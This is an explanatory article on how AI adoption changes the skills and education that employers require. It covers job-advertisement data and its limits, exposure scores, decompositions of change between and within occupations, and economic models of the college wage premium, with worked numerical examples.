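# How AI adoption changes the skills and education that jobs require

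## What does it mean for AI to change what a job requires?

Labour economists study how the skills and qualifications that employers ask for change when firms start to build, buy or use artificial intelligence (AI). Research on this grew quickly after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and text-producing AI reached ordinary offices. Researchers disagree about whether AI raises or lowers these requirements. Employers who recruit people to build AI systems mostly want graduates, so more such jobs should mean more demand for education. But AI also drafts, calculates and summarises, work that employers have long paid graduates to do, and it may allow people who never went to university to do some hard tasks.

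Some of this dispute is about facts, but much of it comes from researchers using the same term while counting different jobs or measuring different things about the same job.

### What one job requires

A task is a unit of work, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. For example, O\*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, a public page from an occupational database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, lists 28 tasks for an occupation that had about 1.6 million jobs in the United States in 2024. These clerks match order forms with invoices, prepare the payroll, report discrepancies in the records, file papers and answer the telephone.

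A skill requirement is a skill that an employer says an applicant must have. It applies to a particular job advertisement rather than to the whole occupation, so one firm hiring a bookkeeping clerk may require QuickBooks, an accounting program, while another asks only for Excel. An education requirement is the lowest qualification that an employer says it will accept, and this also varies. *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, says that some employers require or prefer college courses or a degree, while others accept a high school diploma. The Bureau lists the typical entry-level education as "some college, no degree", which describes the usual way into the occupation rather than any particular employer's requirement.

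Expertise is the specialised knowledge, training or credentials that a person needs to do a task at a professional level. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) models it as a ladder. A worker can do every task at or below their own rung and none above it, so expertise earns higher pay and keeps out people who lack it. Among the clerk's tasks, finding out why two ledgers don't match takes expertise and filing does not. Whether a task counts as expert depends on the job, though. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives the example of proofreading, which is inexpert work for a professor and expert work for an editorial assistant.

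Expertise is distinct from schooling. Autor and Thompson scored tasks by how specialised the vocabulary in their descriptions is, and found that occupations one standard deviation higher on this scale paid 16% to 31% more, even after allowing for education and type of occupation. In *Expertise*, lecture slides with the same title as their first paper, Autor and Thompson (2026) add that difficult knowledge earns this premium only if it is scarce and serves a goal with market value. Crossing guards and air traffic controllers both direct traffic to prevent collisions, but the median controller earns $137,380 a year and the median guard $36,370.

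A job's tasks, the expertise they require, the skills listed in job advertisements and the education employers ask for can all change separately. Suppose software takes over a clerk's data entry and leaves more time for analysing clients' books, which is roughly what the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects. The clerk's tasks have changed, and the remaining ones require more expertise. The employer may or may not mention data analysis in its next advertisement, and it could keep accepting a high school diploma for years. Someone who claims that AI "raises requirements" for clerks might mean any of these changes.

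### AI jobs, exposed occupations and adopting firms

Studies also differ in whose requirements they describe. An AI job is one whose advertisement asks for at least one AI skill, meaning a skill in building, running or using AI systems. *By Degree(s)* (Galeano, Hodge and Ruder, 2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, lists 349 such skills, from machine learning and speech recognition to Apache Spark, a data-processing engine that developers often use for machine learning. By that list, AI jobs made up 1.7% of US online job advertisements in 2024 (nearly 628,000), up from about 0.5% in 2010, though a stricter list would count fewer jobs.

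An AI-exposed occupation is one in which AI could do or speed up much of the work, whether or not employers use AI or mention it. An AI-adopting firm is one that uses or invests in AI, and its jobs can range from machine-learning engineer to cleaner. Dodini and Smith report in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* that two-thirds of firms in a May 2026 survey of Texas businesses used AI, up from 40% two years earlier. Even if the share of AI jobs has grown several times over since 2024, most of the jobs that adopting firms advertise must be jobs other than AI jobs.

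The three groups overlap only partly, as some invented examples show. A bookkeeping clerk at a family firm that doesn't use AI in its office is in an exposed occupation, but does not have an AI job or an AI-adopting employer. A sales assistant in a shop whose head office uses AI to forecast its orders works for an adopting firm, but the job otherwise has nothing to do with AI. It is harder to find an AI job that belongs to neither of the other groups, because researchers often count a firm as an adopter when it recruits AI specialists. One possible example is a maintenance technician's job at a factory that has not yet used AI and wants someone to look after its first computer-vision camera. Many jobs belong to all three groups, such as that of a software developer whom a bank hires to build AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step work on their own.

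The measured effect of AI on hiring can depend on which groups are compared. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) studied 34.8 million US job advertisements from publicly traded companies. It measured each company's exposure by how strongly its share returns moved with weekly growth in the use of AI agents. This measure reflects what investors expect rather than adoption itself, although companies with high scores later mentioned AI agents more often in their filings. For companies one standard deviation higher on this measure, growth in advertisements over the next six months was 2.11% lower. Exposure scores for occupations did little to predict this growth. The paper also sorted advertisements by whether employers expected applicants to use AI tools. After an improved coding agent was released in September 2025, growth was 5.23% lower among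 advertisements without that expectation and changed little among the rest.

### What job advertisements leave out

Most evidence on requirements comes from online job advertisements, and much of that from one company, Lightcast (formerly Burning Glass Technologies). Its software copies advertisements from job boards and company websites, and has drawn on more than 220,000 sources over the years. According to Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, the company then discards up to 80% of them as duplicates, comparing job title, employer and place over a 60-day window. The software also extracts the occupation, the education level and, on average, 13 skills from each posting. No survey offers this much detail this quickly. But Lightcast describes postings as "a measure of recruitment marketing" and not a count of vacancies. In its example, a job that an employer posts every day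 for a year is counted six times.

Online job advertisements miss jobs that employers fill by word of mouth. Dodini and Smith report that Lightcast under-represents farming, construction, building maintenance and personal services, and *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) adds that online advertisements over-represent highly educated workers and large firms. An OECD working paper, *How well do online job postings match national sources*, compared Lightcast with official statistics in large English-speaking countries and found a considerably better match for regions than for occupations or industries. Research on education requirements, however, needs accurate data on occupations more than on regions. Most of the missing jobs probably need no degree, so advertisements make the economy as a whole appear to require more education than it does.

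Blank education fields in job advertisement data can distort estimates of how many jobs require a degree. *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* summarises checks that found an education requirement for only 53% of Burning Glass advertisements and put the accuracy of that field below 80%. Suppose that 53 of 100 advertisements name a qualification, and 30 of those ask for at least a bachelor's degree. If a researcher drops the blanks, 57% of jobs require a degree; if the researcher treats blanks as "no requirement", 30% do. A blank is also different from an employer's statement that any level of education is acceptable. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) reports an explicit education requirement in 65.8% of 752.6 million Chinese advertisements. Most of the others say "education unrestricted", which the study keeps as a separate category. Lightcast tags an advertisement "Unspecified"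 when it finds no requirement. When an employer names several acceptable levels, Lightcast records them all, so researchers have to pick out the lowest themselves.

Two teams that download the same years of Lightcast data on different dates may also get different counts, because Lightcast runs its latest software over its entire archive every month. When it introduced the skill "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, for example, it could find that skill in advertisements from earlier years. Rerunning the software keeps definitions constant over time.

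Job advertisements also don't show whether anyone was hired. *Pay and Beyond* (2025), a study of the rewards for AI skills, points out that advertisement data don't capture how employers choose among candidates, and miss firms that retrain their own staff or bring in contractors instead. One advertisement may also represent several vacancies or none.

An employer that would accept a high school diploma can still hire a college graduate, and one that advertised for a degree can hire someone without one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Education and training data* therefore separates the education that people typically need to enter an occupation from the education that its workers have. Among bookkeeping clerks in 2024, Data USA's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks* counts 412,174 people with some college, 302,244 with a high school education and 195,943 with a bachelor's degree,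 which is more than the occupation typically requires for entry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Measures of education and training* gives several reasons for such gaps, including that some people work below their qualifications, some choose to, and the workforce as a whole becomes more educated over time. Workers can also have less education than applicants now need, because the requirements may have been lower when they entered. A rising share of graduates among clerks is therefore weak evidence that employers have begun to ask for degrees.

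Researchers use other records to fill some of these gaps. O\*NET describes tasks, skills and knowledge for about a thousand occupations, based largely on reports from workers and occupational experts. It changes slowly; 208 of the 912 occupations with such data received new data in the August 2026 release, according to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026). It also gives each occupation a single profile, so clerks at a bank and clerks at a construction firm get the same description. Payroll records show who holds a job and whether employment is growing, but they generally lack the task content of the jobs that firms advertise, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026).

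### How an exposure score works

To build an exposure score, researchers usually split a job into tasks, grade each task by what AI can do with it, and average the grades. Wang and colleagues did this for 9.4 million US advertisements, with a grading scheme that they adapted from earlier work on occupations. One language model extracted between three and ten tasks from each advertisement, and a second graded them. A task is directly exposed if an off-the-shelf AI tool could cut the time it takes by at least half at the same quality. It is indirectly exposed if that would take some extra software on top of the tool. Any other task is unexposed. Tasks that belong to a specialised skill have a weight of 2 and the rest a weight of 1, and the score is

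$$\text{exposure} = \text{direct share} + 0.5 \times \text{indirect share},$$

which runs from 0 to 1.

One of their examples is an advertisement for a senior technical consultant, which lists eight tasks. The seven specialised tasks have a weight of 2 each and the one common task has a weight of 1, for a total of 15. Two of the specialised tasks, including developing AI agents that search company documents, are indirectly exposed and make up 4/15, or 0.27, of the total weight. The other tasks are directly exposed and make up the remaining 0.73. Indirect exposure counts half, so the score is 0.73 plus half of 0.27, or 0.87. An advertisement for a retail sales associate scores below 0.1 because its only exposed task is monitoring stock levels, which is indirectly exposed.

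Other scores use different data. Dodini and Smith use a measure from the AI company Anthropic, which matches O\*NET tasks to what people do with its model Claude. On that measure, AI can automate nearly 5% of a medical records technician's tasks. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) bases its scores on abilities instead of tasks. The consultancy's experts rate how well ten kinds of AI can perform each of 52 human abilities, such as written comprehension, and weight the ratings by how much an occupation relies on each ability. Lawyers score 0.974 on a scale from 0 to 1. This does not mean that AI can do 97% of a lawyer's work, and the score is not comparable with the technician's 5%.

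All of the scores tend to be highest in high-education occupations, but none of them shows whether workers gain or lose, and PwC states that a higher score does not imply job loss. A fixed score for each occupation also misses any change in the work. In the advertisements that Wang and colleagues graded, average exposure rose to 0.415 in early 2022 and then fell to 0.378 during 2023. Comparisons between more and less exposed occupations can also mislead. Wang and colleagues cite other researchers' finding that highly exposed occupations cluster in industries that are sensitive to interest rates, such as finance and information, so a fall in hiring there may have little to do with AI.

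### Changes between and within occupations

Suppose the share of job advertisements requiring a degree goes up. Employers may be asking for degrees in jobs where they did not ask before, or they may be advertising more of the jobs that always required one. A hypothetical labour market with two occupations shows how to tell these apart.

| | Share of advertisements, before | Degree required, before | Share of advertisements, after | Degree required, after |
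|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 40% | 80% | 50% | 84% |
| Clerks | 60% | 20% | 50% | 20% |
| All advertisements | 100% | 44% | 100% | 52% |

The average has risen by 8 percentage points. The between-occupation change is what would have happened if only the mix of jobs had moved. Analysts gain 10 points of the market at their old degree rate of 80%, which adds 8, and clerks lose 10 points at 20%, which takes away 2, leaving 6. The within-occupation change holds the old mix fixed and lets only the degree rates move: analysts, at 40% of the market, go up by 4 points, which adds 1.6, and clerks add nothing. The last 0.4 is an interaction. It arises because analysts became more numerous and more demanding at the same time (10% of 4 points). In general, with $w$ for an occupation's share of advertisements, $d$ for its degree rate and a prime for the later date,

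$$\Delta = \sum (w'-w)\,d \;+\; \sum w\,(d'-d) \;+\; \sum (w'-w)(d'-d).$$

Wang and colleagues apply this formula to exposure instead of degrees, and trace it to a decomposition Kitagawa published in 1955. Some researchers prefer to split the interaction equally, which would give a between component of 6.2 points and a within component of 1.8.

In the invented market, three-quarters of the rise occurs without any employer changing its requirements. A clerk looking for work as a clerk must meet the same requirements as before but has fewer openings to apply for. If the 8 points had come from changes within occupations, the same clerk might need to go back to college.

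The split depends on how finely the researcher divides the jobs. If "analysts" covers both budget analysts and data scientists, and firms shift towards data scientists, then some of that 1.6 is a change in the mix of jobs that the broad label hides. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing jobs into about 25,000 cells, each combining an occupation, industry and seniority level. The calculation also assumes that changes in the advertisements reflect real changes in hiring and job requirements. When a data company adds new websites to its collection, the mix of jobs can shift even if no firm has changed its hiring, and *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* acknowledges that real growth and wider coverage cannot be fully separated in its Chinese data. Employers who now write their advertisements with AI may also list different requirements for a job that has stayed the same, which would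 be counted as change within the job.

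## Why might AI raise or lower the demand for educated workers?

### The race between education and technology

In 1974 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described the pay of educated workers as the outcome of a race between new technology, which raises employers' demand for them, and schools and universities, which raise the supply. The college wage premium, the percentage by which graduates' pay exceeds that of workers without a degree, rises when demand grows faster than supply and falls when supply grows faster. Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy fitted this idea to US pay data in 1992, and Goldin and Katz (2007), in *The Race between Education and Technology*, applied it to the years from 1890 to 2005. They concluded that slower growth in the supply of college workers from about 1980 was a major reason the premium then surged.

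Acemoglu and Autor (2012), in *What Does Human Capital Do?*, set out the formula behind the race. Leaving out a constant, which has no effect on changes over time, it is

$$\ln\left(\frac{w_H}{w_L}\right)=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}\,\ln\left(\frac{A_H}{A_L}\right)-\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\ln\left(\frac{H}{L}\right).$$

Here $w_H$ is the wage of high-skill workers (in practice, graduates) and $w_L$ is the wage of everyone else. $H$ and $L$ are the amounts of labour each group supplies, and $A_H$ and $A_L$ measure how productive technology makes each group. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how readily employers swap one group for the other. If $\sigma$ is 1.5, a 1% rise in graduates' relative pay leads employers to use about 1.5% fewer graduates relative to other workers. Acemoglu and Autor put most estimates between 1.4 and 2.

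Suppose $\sigma$ is 1.5 and graduates earn 1.6 times as much as other workers, a premium of 60%. The two fractions in the formula are then 1/3 and 2/3.

- If technology raises $A_H/A_L$ by 10%, its logarithm rises by 0.095 and the logarithm of relative pay by a third of that, 0.032. Relative pay goes up by 3.2%, to 1.65, and the premium becomes 65%.
- If $H/L$ rises by 10% instead, the logarithm of relative pay falls by two-thirds of 0.095, or 0.064. Relative pay drops by 6.2%, to 1.50, and the premium becomes 50%.

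Technology would have to raise graduates' relative productivity by 21% to cancel out the effect of a 10% rise in their relative numbers on their wage premium. Higher productivity raises the premium only because $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers, is above 1. If employers could hardly substitute one group for the other, firms would need fewer graduates as they became more productive, and the premium would fall.

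Researchers do not observe $A_H/A_L$ directly, so they usually assume that it follows a smooth trend and infer the trend from pay and supply. *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* (Autor, Goldin and Katz, 2020) used this method, with an elasticity of about 1.62, and matched most of the movement in the US premium between 1914 and 2017. But it also found a puzzling slowdown in the growth of demand for graduates from the early 1990s, just when computers were spreading through offices. Acemoglu and Autor report that a version of the model fitted to 1963–1987 predicts a rise of about 28% in graduates' relative pay between 1992 and 2008, whereas the actual rise was about 13%.

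The larger difficulty in applying this model to AI is that $A_H$ and $A_L$ multiply a group's productivity in all of its work. The model therefore cannot represent a machine that takes over one task and leaves the rest alone. Any technical progress in the model raises both groups' wages, yet the real earnings of American men with only a high school education fell by about 11% between 1979 and 1992. With only two groups of workers, the model also cannot describe the loss of jobs in the middle. Sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 58.9% of US employment in 1979 to 44.5% in 2010. *Unpacking Skill Bias* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) adds that $A_H$ would have needed to grow by 11.3% a year to produce the rise in the premium between 1963 and 1987. That would have raised productivity across the whole economy by at least 1.9% a year, but productivity actually grew by 1.2%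 a year.

The formula can therefore show a fall in the demand for graduates but not its cause. *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, includes the abstract of a paper that reports the first sustained fall in relative demand for college workers in a series that goes back to 1914. In the race model, this would appear only as a fall in $A_H/A_L$. To look for a cause, the researchers turned to the tasks that people do.

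### How computers came to favour graduates

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, asked which tasks a computer could perform. Computers at the time followed explicit instructions, so they could take over "routine" tasks, meaning those that a programmer could write out step by step. These included much of the calculating that bookkeepers and cashiers did. People kept the many tasks they could do without being able to state the rules they followed, such as driving through city traffic or persuading a client.

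Computers also made some of the remaining work more valuable. For instance, a lawyer who can search the whole literature does better legal research. Graduates had an advantage in this kind of analysis and communication, so demand for them rose even though nobody had designed computers specifically for them.

Autor, Levy and Murnane tested this with descriptions of US jobs from 1960 to 1998. Industries that computerised quickly also moved away from routine tasks. This shift was small in the 1960s and sped up in each later decade. They estimate that changes in tasks could explain 60% of the shift in demand towards college workers between 1970 and 1998, though they describe part of this calculation as illustrative because firms choose their computers and their mix of tasks together. Almost half of the estimated effect came from changes within occupations. For example, a government handbook described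 secretaries' work in 1976 as mostly typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers. By 2000, its description included training new staff and doing research on the internet.

Acemoglu and Autor turned this into a more general model. In it, tasks range from the simplest to the most complex, and workers with low, middle and high skill each do the range of tasks in which they have a comparative advantage, meaning the tasks they do best relative to the other groups. If a machine takes over part of the middle range, middle-skill workers have to move into tasks they do less well. Their pay can then fall while total output rises, which cannot happen in the race model.

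### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

In this approach, a technology can have up to three effects on the demand for labour, which Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) define in *Automation and New Tasks*. The displacement effect is the work people lose when a machine takes over their task. The productivity effect is the extra demand that cheaper production creates for the tasks people still do. The reinstatement effect is the demand for labour that comes from new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, such as database design and computer security.

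Suppose an insurer gives AI 30% of the work on each claim, and lower prices bring in 20% more claims. It would then need 0.7 × 1.2, or 84%, of its original staff hours. To keep all its staff busy, the insurer would need 43% more claims, or it could move the spare staff to a new task, such as investigating fraud that used AI-made documents. When a machine is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces, prices barely fall, so the displacement effect is likely to outweigh any increase in demand.

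Whether graduates gain depends on who did the automated tasks and who gets the new ones. In *Unpacking Skill Bias*, Acemoglu and Restrepo show that if automation takes a small share $s$ of the tasks of workers without degrees, weighted by productivity, the logarithm of graduates' relative pay rises by $s/\sigma$. With $\sigma$ at 1.5, a loss of 6% raises graduates' relative pay by 4%. If graduates had done those tasks instead, their relative pay would fall by 4%. They note that AI may automate graduates' tasks, much as the machines of the Industrial Revolution took over the work of skilled weavers.

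New tasks have not always gone to graduates. Between 1947 and 1987, US industries with more new tasks had weaker growth in relative demand for college workers. Between 1987 and 2016 the relationship reversed, and a 10% increase in the measure of new tasks was associated with a 7% increase in relative demand for them. These measures are indirect, because Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred both automation and new tasks from changes in labour's share of each industry's income.

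The task approach only partly explains past changes in the demand for workers. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) divided US workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, race and birthplace. Automation and new tasks accounted for 67% to 84% of the differences in wage growth between these groups from 1980 to 2016. But the workforce also became much more educated over those years, which by itself should have lowered graduates' relative pay. Including the demand that must have offset this effect leaves about 82% of the shift in demand unexplained. This is a reason to use the task approach to think about AI rather than to forecast its effects.

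### Why generative AI could break the pattern

In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane wrote that hardly any computer technology could reason from a model, tackle an unfamiliar problem or argue persuasively. Generative AI now does all three. It learns from examples, so people no longer need to write rules for a task before a machine can do it. Computers used to take over routine work, while graduates kept the work that required analysis and language. That division has mostly disappeared, at least for work done on a screen.

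del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, compared exposure scores from many studies and found that they agree in pointing to high-wage jobs. If exposure means displacement, the theory that explained why computers helped graduates now predicts that AI will hurt them. It could also change which abilities pay among people with the same education: Freund and Mann, in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, project a higher return to social skills and a lower one to analytical skills.

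An occupation can be highly exposed to AI and still grow. If a law firm can draft contracts at a tenth of the old cost, it may sell many more of them, and a lawyer still has to negotiate each one. Demand for workers also depends on whether AI takes over the expert or the inexpert parts of a job, which is the main subject of Autor and Thompson's work on expertise.

AI may also increase the number of people who can do a job, which is easy to confuse with a fall in demand. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) gives the example of nurse practitioners who use AI guidance for parts of diagnosis that used to require a physician. Patients want at least as much diagnosis as before, but physicians have new competitors. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) calls this kind of change "simplification" and models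 it separately from automation.

### Why adopting AI takes skilled people

Firms also need labour, much of it skilled, to put AI into use. Autor, Levy and Murnane quote the management writer Peter Drucker, who predicted in 1954 that automation would require huge numbers of highly trained people to design, build, maintain and direct the new machines. A firm may need such people even if AI later reduces its demand for graduates in other jobs.

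The most obvious need is for workers who can build AI systems. Someone has to connect a model to the firm's records, test it on real cases and stop it from leaking data. Firms that buy a finished product can leave most of this work to the seller, so the demand may be concentrated in a few software companies rather than spread across every firm that adopts AI.

Checking AI's output requires knowledge of the subject rather than of AI. A person who can't write a sound contract will often miss the fault in a bad one. *The AI-Driven Skill Premium* (Hidalgo-Pérez, 2026) presents a model that assumes, rather than shows, that a worker's gain from AI depends on their human capital and on the cost of supervising the output. Employers may also decide to check very little. In controlled experiments on simple tasks, inexperienced people tend to gain most from AI, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn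 that some of them may be pasting in its output unchanged. Where mistakes do little harm, an employer might accept this and save the expert's salary.

Employers that adopt AI have to decide which tasks to give it, redesign jobs around the rest and retrain staff. By September 2025 this reorganisation had barely begun in traditional companies, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, even where individual workers had become more productive. Work had changed more in open-source software, where developers spent more of their time coding and less managing projects. Reorganising therefore takes skilled managers, but may leave them with less to coordinate afterwards.

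### Temporary and lasting demand

A firm that hires ten engineers to install an AI system might need only two of them once it runs smoothly. *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026) finds this pattern in text data on many earlier technologies, which needed a lot of skill when they were new and less as they aged. It also finds that the creation of new technologies sped up in the 1970s and tapered off in the 2000s. In a model based on these findings, the college premium rises by 32% and then starts to fall in the 2010s.

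In their account, a faster flow of new things to learn is enough to raise demand for graduates, even if computers favour them no more than earlier machines did. If firms introduce ten new systems a year and each one occupies 20 graduates for its first three years, 600 graduates are doing this work at any time. Each assignment is temporary, but the total stays at 600 as long as firms keep introducing ten systems a year, and eventually falls to 300 if they introduce only five. The length of any AI-driven boom in skilled hiring may therefore depend less on how hard the first systems are to install than on how often firms have to replace them.

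The same mechanism should raise the premium first in dense cities, where new technologies arrive early, and among younger workers, who learn them faster. *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium*, a digest from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the mechanism accounts for half of the extra rise in the premium among young workers compared with older ones.

The need for educated workers to check AI's output could last much longer than the need for them to install AI, since checking is worth paying for as long as AI's mistakes cost more than the checker does. New tasks could also create a lasting need for graduates, if graduates turn out to be better at them.

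### What each account predicts

These accounts differ in what researchers should see in job advertisements, employment and pay.

| If AI mainly... | Job advertisements | Employment and pay |
|---|---|---|
| makes graduates more productive in all their work | shift towards high-education occupations | The premium rises unless the supply of graduates outruns demand; other workers' pay rises too |
| takes over graduates' tasks | fall in exposed high-education occupations | Graduates move to other work and the premium falls |
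| takes over remaining routine tasks | fall for clerks, and ask for more analysis and communication | The premium rises; clerks' pay may fall |
| creates new tasks | show new job titles and skills | Whichever group is better at the new tasks gains |
| simplifies hard tasks | accept lower qualifications within the same occupation | More people enter the occupation and its relative pay falls |
| creates a temporary need for adopters | ask for high qualifications at first, then lower ones for the same kind of AI job | The premium rises and then falls, starting with young workers and dense cities |
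| creates a lasting need for checkers | keep asking for subject knowledge years after adoption | Experts in adopting firms keep their advantage |

Some of these effects are hard to tell apart early on. A job advertisement from a firm's first year with AI looks much the same whether the firm's need for educated workers is temporary or lasting. Researchers therefore have to follow the same kind of job for several years, and generative AI has been in offices only since late 2022. Pay data can also be misleading, because the wage premium for graduates falls both when AI takes over their tasks and when it lets other people do them. Employment in the occupation helps distinguish these two cases. It should shrink if AI has replaced the work, unless cheaper services bring in enough new customers, and grow if AI has opened the work to more people.

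## Do jobs that need AI skills ask for more skills and higher qualifications?

As a group, advertised AI jobs require degrees more often than other advertised jobs do. They also require a wider range of skills, though not clearly more years of experience. The OECD's *AI and skills* (2026), a policy brief from an organisation of mostly rich countries, concludes that AI is "raising the skills bar". But many AI jobs are for software developers and data scientists, whose employers wanted degrees and long lists of skills well before ChatGPT. It is harder to tell how much more an employer asks for when it adds AI to a job that is otherwise the same.

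### Who wanted AI skills between 2010 and 2022

*The Demand for AI Skills in the Labor Market* (Alekseeva, Azar and colleagues, 2021) found that demand for AI skills in US job advertisements rose dramatically from 2010 to 2019. Demand was highest in computing occupations, followed by architecture and engineering, the sciences, and management. Firms with the highest demand for AI skills tended to have larger market values, more cash and higher spending on research and development. Such firms may well ask for more skills and higher qualifications in every job they advertise, so a gap in requirements between AI jobs and all other jobs could have as much to do with the employer as with AI.

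Borgonovi, Calvino and colleagues (2023), in *Emerging trends in AI skill demand across 14 OECD countries*, studied job advertisements from 2019 to 2022. They counted a job as an AI job only if the advertisement named one specific AI skill or at least two generic ones, which is a stricter definition than most. The share of these jobs grew by a third on average, but the highest share in any country was only 0.84%, in the United States in 2022. About a third of AI jobs asked for skills related to machine learning.

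In the United States, the study found that around 20% of the other skills in these advertisements were foundational or social and emotional skills. According to the researchers' article on the economics website VoxEU, employers want good communicators in all sorts of jobs, but they asked for leadership, management, innovation, research, problem solving and mentoring more often in AI jobs than in others. The firms that posted the most AI jobs were keener than other AI employers on people who combined technical expertise with leadership, innovation and problem solving. Working with AI may require this combination, but these firms may also have been hiring more senior people, such as heads of new AI teams, and advertisements for senior jobs would ask for leadership with or without AI.

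### What UK employers asked for between 2021 and 2023

The UK government published a more detailed vacancy analysis, *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Donaldson, 2026), on 28 January 2026. It uses Lightcast job advertisements from January 2021 to December 2023, so only the last 13 months of data come after the release of ChatGPT.

Donaldson, of the consultancy Perspective Economics, ran three searches on about 26.2 million UK job advertisements, using job titles, occupations and listed skills, to identify three groups of workers. "AI experts", such as machine-learning and computer-vision engineers, develop AI systems. "AI specialists", such as software engineers who work with machine-learning libraries, have technical jobs in which they build AI into something else. "AI implementers" are the broadest group, which includes the other two and people who work alongside AI, such as product managers,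 consultants and lawyers who deal with AI regulation. Because the groups overlap, their totals can't be added together.

| | Experts | Specialists | Implementers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 54,805 | 118,017 | 448,484 |
| Share of all UK advertisements | 0.21% | 0.45% | 1.7% |
| Advertisements that name a minimum qualification | 57% | 49% | 51% |
| Of those, at least a bachelor's degree | 99% | 93% | 91% |
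| Of those, a master's degree | 29% | 23% | 22% |
| Of those, a PhD | 37% | 27% | 24% |
| At least a bachelor's degree, if a blank means no requirement | 56% | 46% | 47% |

The last row, calculated from Donaldson's figures, shows how much the results depend on how advertisements that name no qualification are counted. Donaldson gives no education figures for non-AI jobs, but *Pay and Beyond* allows a rough comparison with ten million US advertisements of all kinds from 2018 to 2025. Among those that named a qualification, 44% asked for at least a bachelor's degree. If blanks count as no requirement, the figure is 24%. The share for UK implementer jobs is 47 percentage points higher on the first measure and 23 points higher on the second. The gap is large either way, but its size is very uncertain.

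The search for implementers also left out many jobs that seldom need a degree, because it excluded administrative, secretarial, sales, customer service and elementary occupations, along with titles containing words such as "administrator" or "maintenance". It would have missed an advert for an office administrator who could use ChatGPT, for example. Some of the 91% therefore results from how the search was designed. Universities probably explain part of the high share of PhDs, since education accounts for 13% of the implementer jobs for which Donaldson could identify the employer's sector, and lecturers are among the common occupations.

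Donaldson reports the skills requested for expert jobs only:

- Python, a programming language: 68%
- data science: 64%
- machine learning: 63%
- SQL, a language for querying databases: 29%
- R, a language for statistics: 21%
- the cloud services AWS and Azure: 18% and 11%

"Data science" and "machine learning" were among the search terms, which partly explains their high figures. The figures for Python and SQL are more informative, and both skills are ordinary requirements for programmers and data analysts. Almost nine in ten expert jobs were for data scientists or software engineers.

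The jobs with the highest education requirements asked for the least experience, although about three-quarters of the advertisements gave no number of years. Among expert jobs that gave one, 67% asked for three years or less, including 28% that asked for no more than one. Among specialist jobs, 44% asked for at least four years, including 11% that asked for more than ten. Donaldson suggests that expert jobs asked for less experience because the field is new and firms were racing to hire new talent. Another reason may be that employers count the years of research in a PhD as education. In the US sample of all jobs, 48% of the advertisements that gave a number asked for three years or more. This is close to the figure for UK specialists, although the bands differ, so there is little sign here that AI jobs demand unusually long experience.

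### The education of people who do AI work

*The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries* (Green and Lamby, 2023) describes the people who could develop and maintain AI systems. It combines job advertisements, which show what employers ask for, with labour force surveys, which show what workers have. On average, two-thirds of these people had a tertiary degree, compared with 38% of all employed people in 2019. The share ranged from just over half in Italy to more than 75% in Lithuania and Belgium.

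The surveys do not record who has AI skills, so Green and Lamby estimated this from people's occupations. They first used US job advertisements to find how often employers in each occupation ask for AI skills. The two highest rates were 5.2% for mathematicians, actuaries and statisticians and 4.9% for software developers. They then applied each occupation's rate to the number of people in that occupation in each country, and to their education.

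Suppose a country has 100 developers, 80 of whom have degrees, and 500 clerks, 100 of whom have degrees. If 5% of advertisements for developers and 0.2% of those for clerks list AI skills, this method counts five developers and one clerk as AI workers. It assumes that they have degrees at the usual rate for their occupation, which gives 4 graduate developers and 0.2 graduate clerks. The method therefore estimates that 70% of AI workers are graduates, compared with 30% of all workers in the country.

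This 40-point gap comes entirely from the mix of occupations, because the method assumes that a developer with AI skills is no more likely to have a degree than any other developer. The same is true of the real gap between two-thirds and 38%. Green and Lamby's figures show that AI work is concentrated in occupations that already employ many graduates, but they cannot show whether it requires more education than other work in the same occupation.

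### Why AI jobs list more skills

The average advertisement in the US sample lists about 14 skills. *Pay and Beyond* cites an Oxford study of UK vacancies that found AI jobs often require a broader set of skills than other jobs.

Part of this difference could arise by chance. One AI skill is enough to make an advertisement an AI job, and a long advertisement has more chances to include one. Suppose half of all advertisements list 5 skills and half list 20, so that the average is 12.5, and that AI skills are scattered among them at random and are rare. An advertisement with 20 skills is then about four times as likely to contain an AI skill as one with 5. Four-fifths of the AI jobs will be long advertisements, and the average AI job will list

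$$0.8 \times 20 + 0.2 \times 5 = 17 \text{ skills.}$$

This is 36% more than the average for all jobs, although AI has had no effect on what any employer asks for. A fair comparison would need to account for the length of the advertisement or follow the same job over time.

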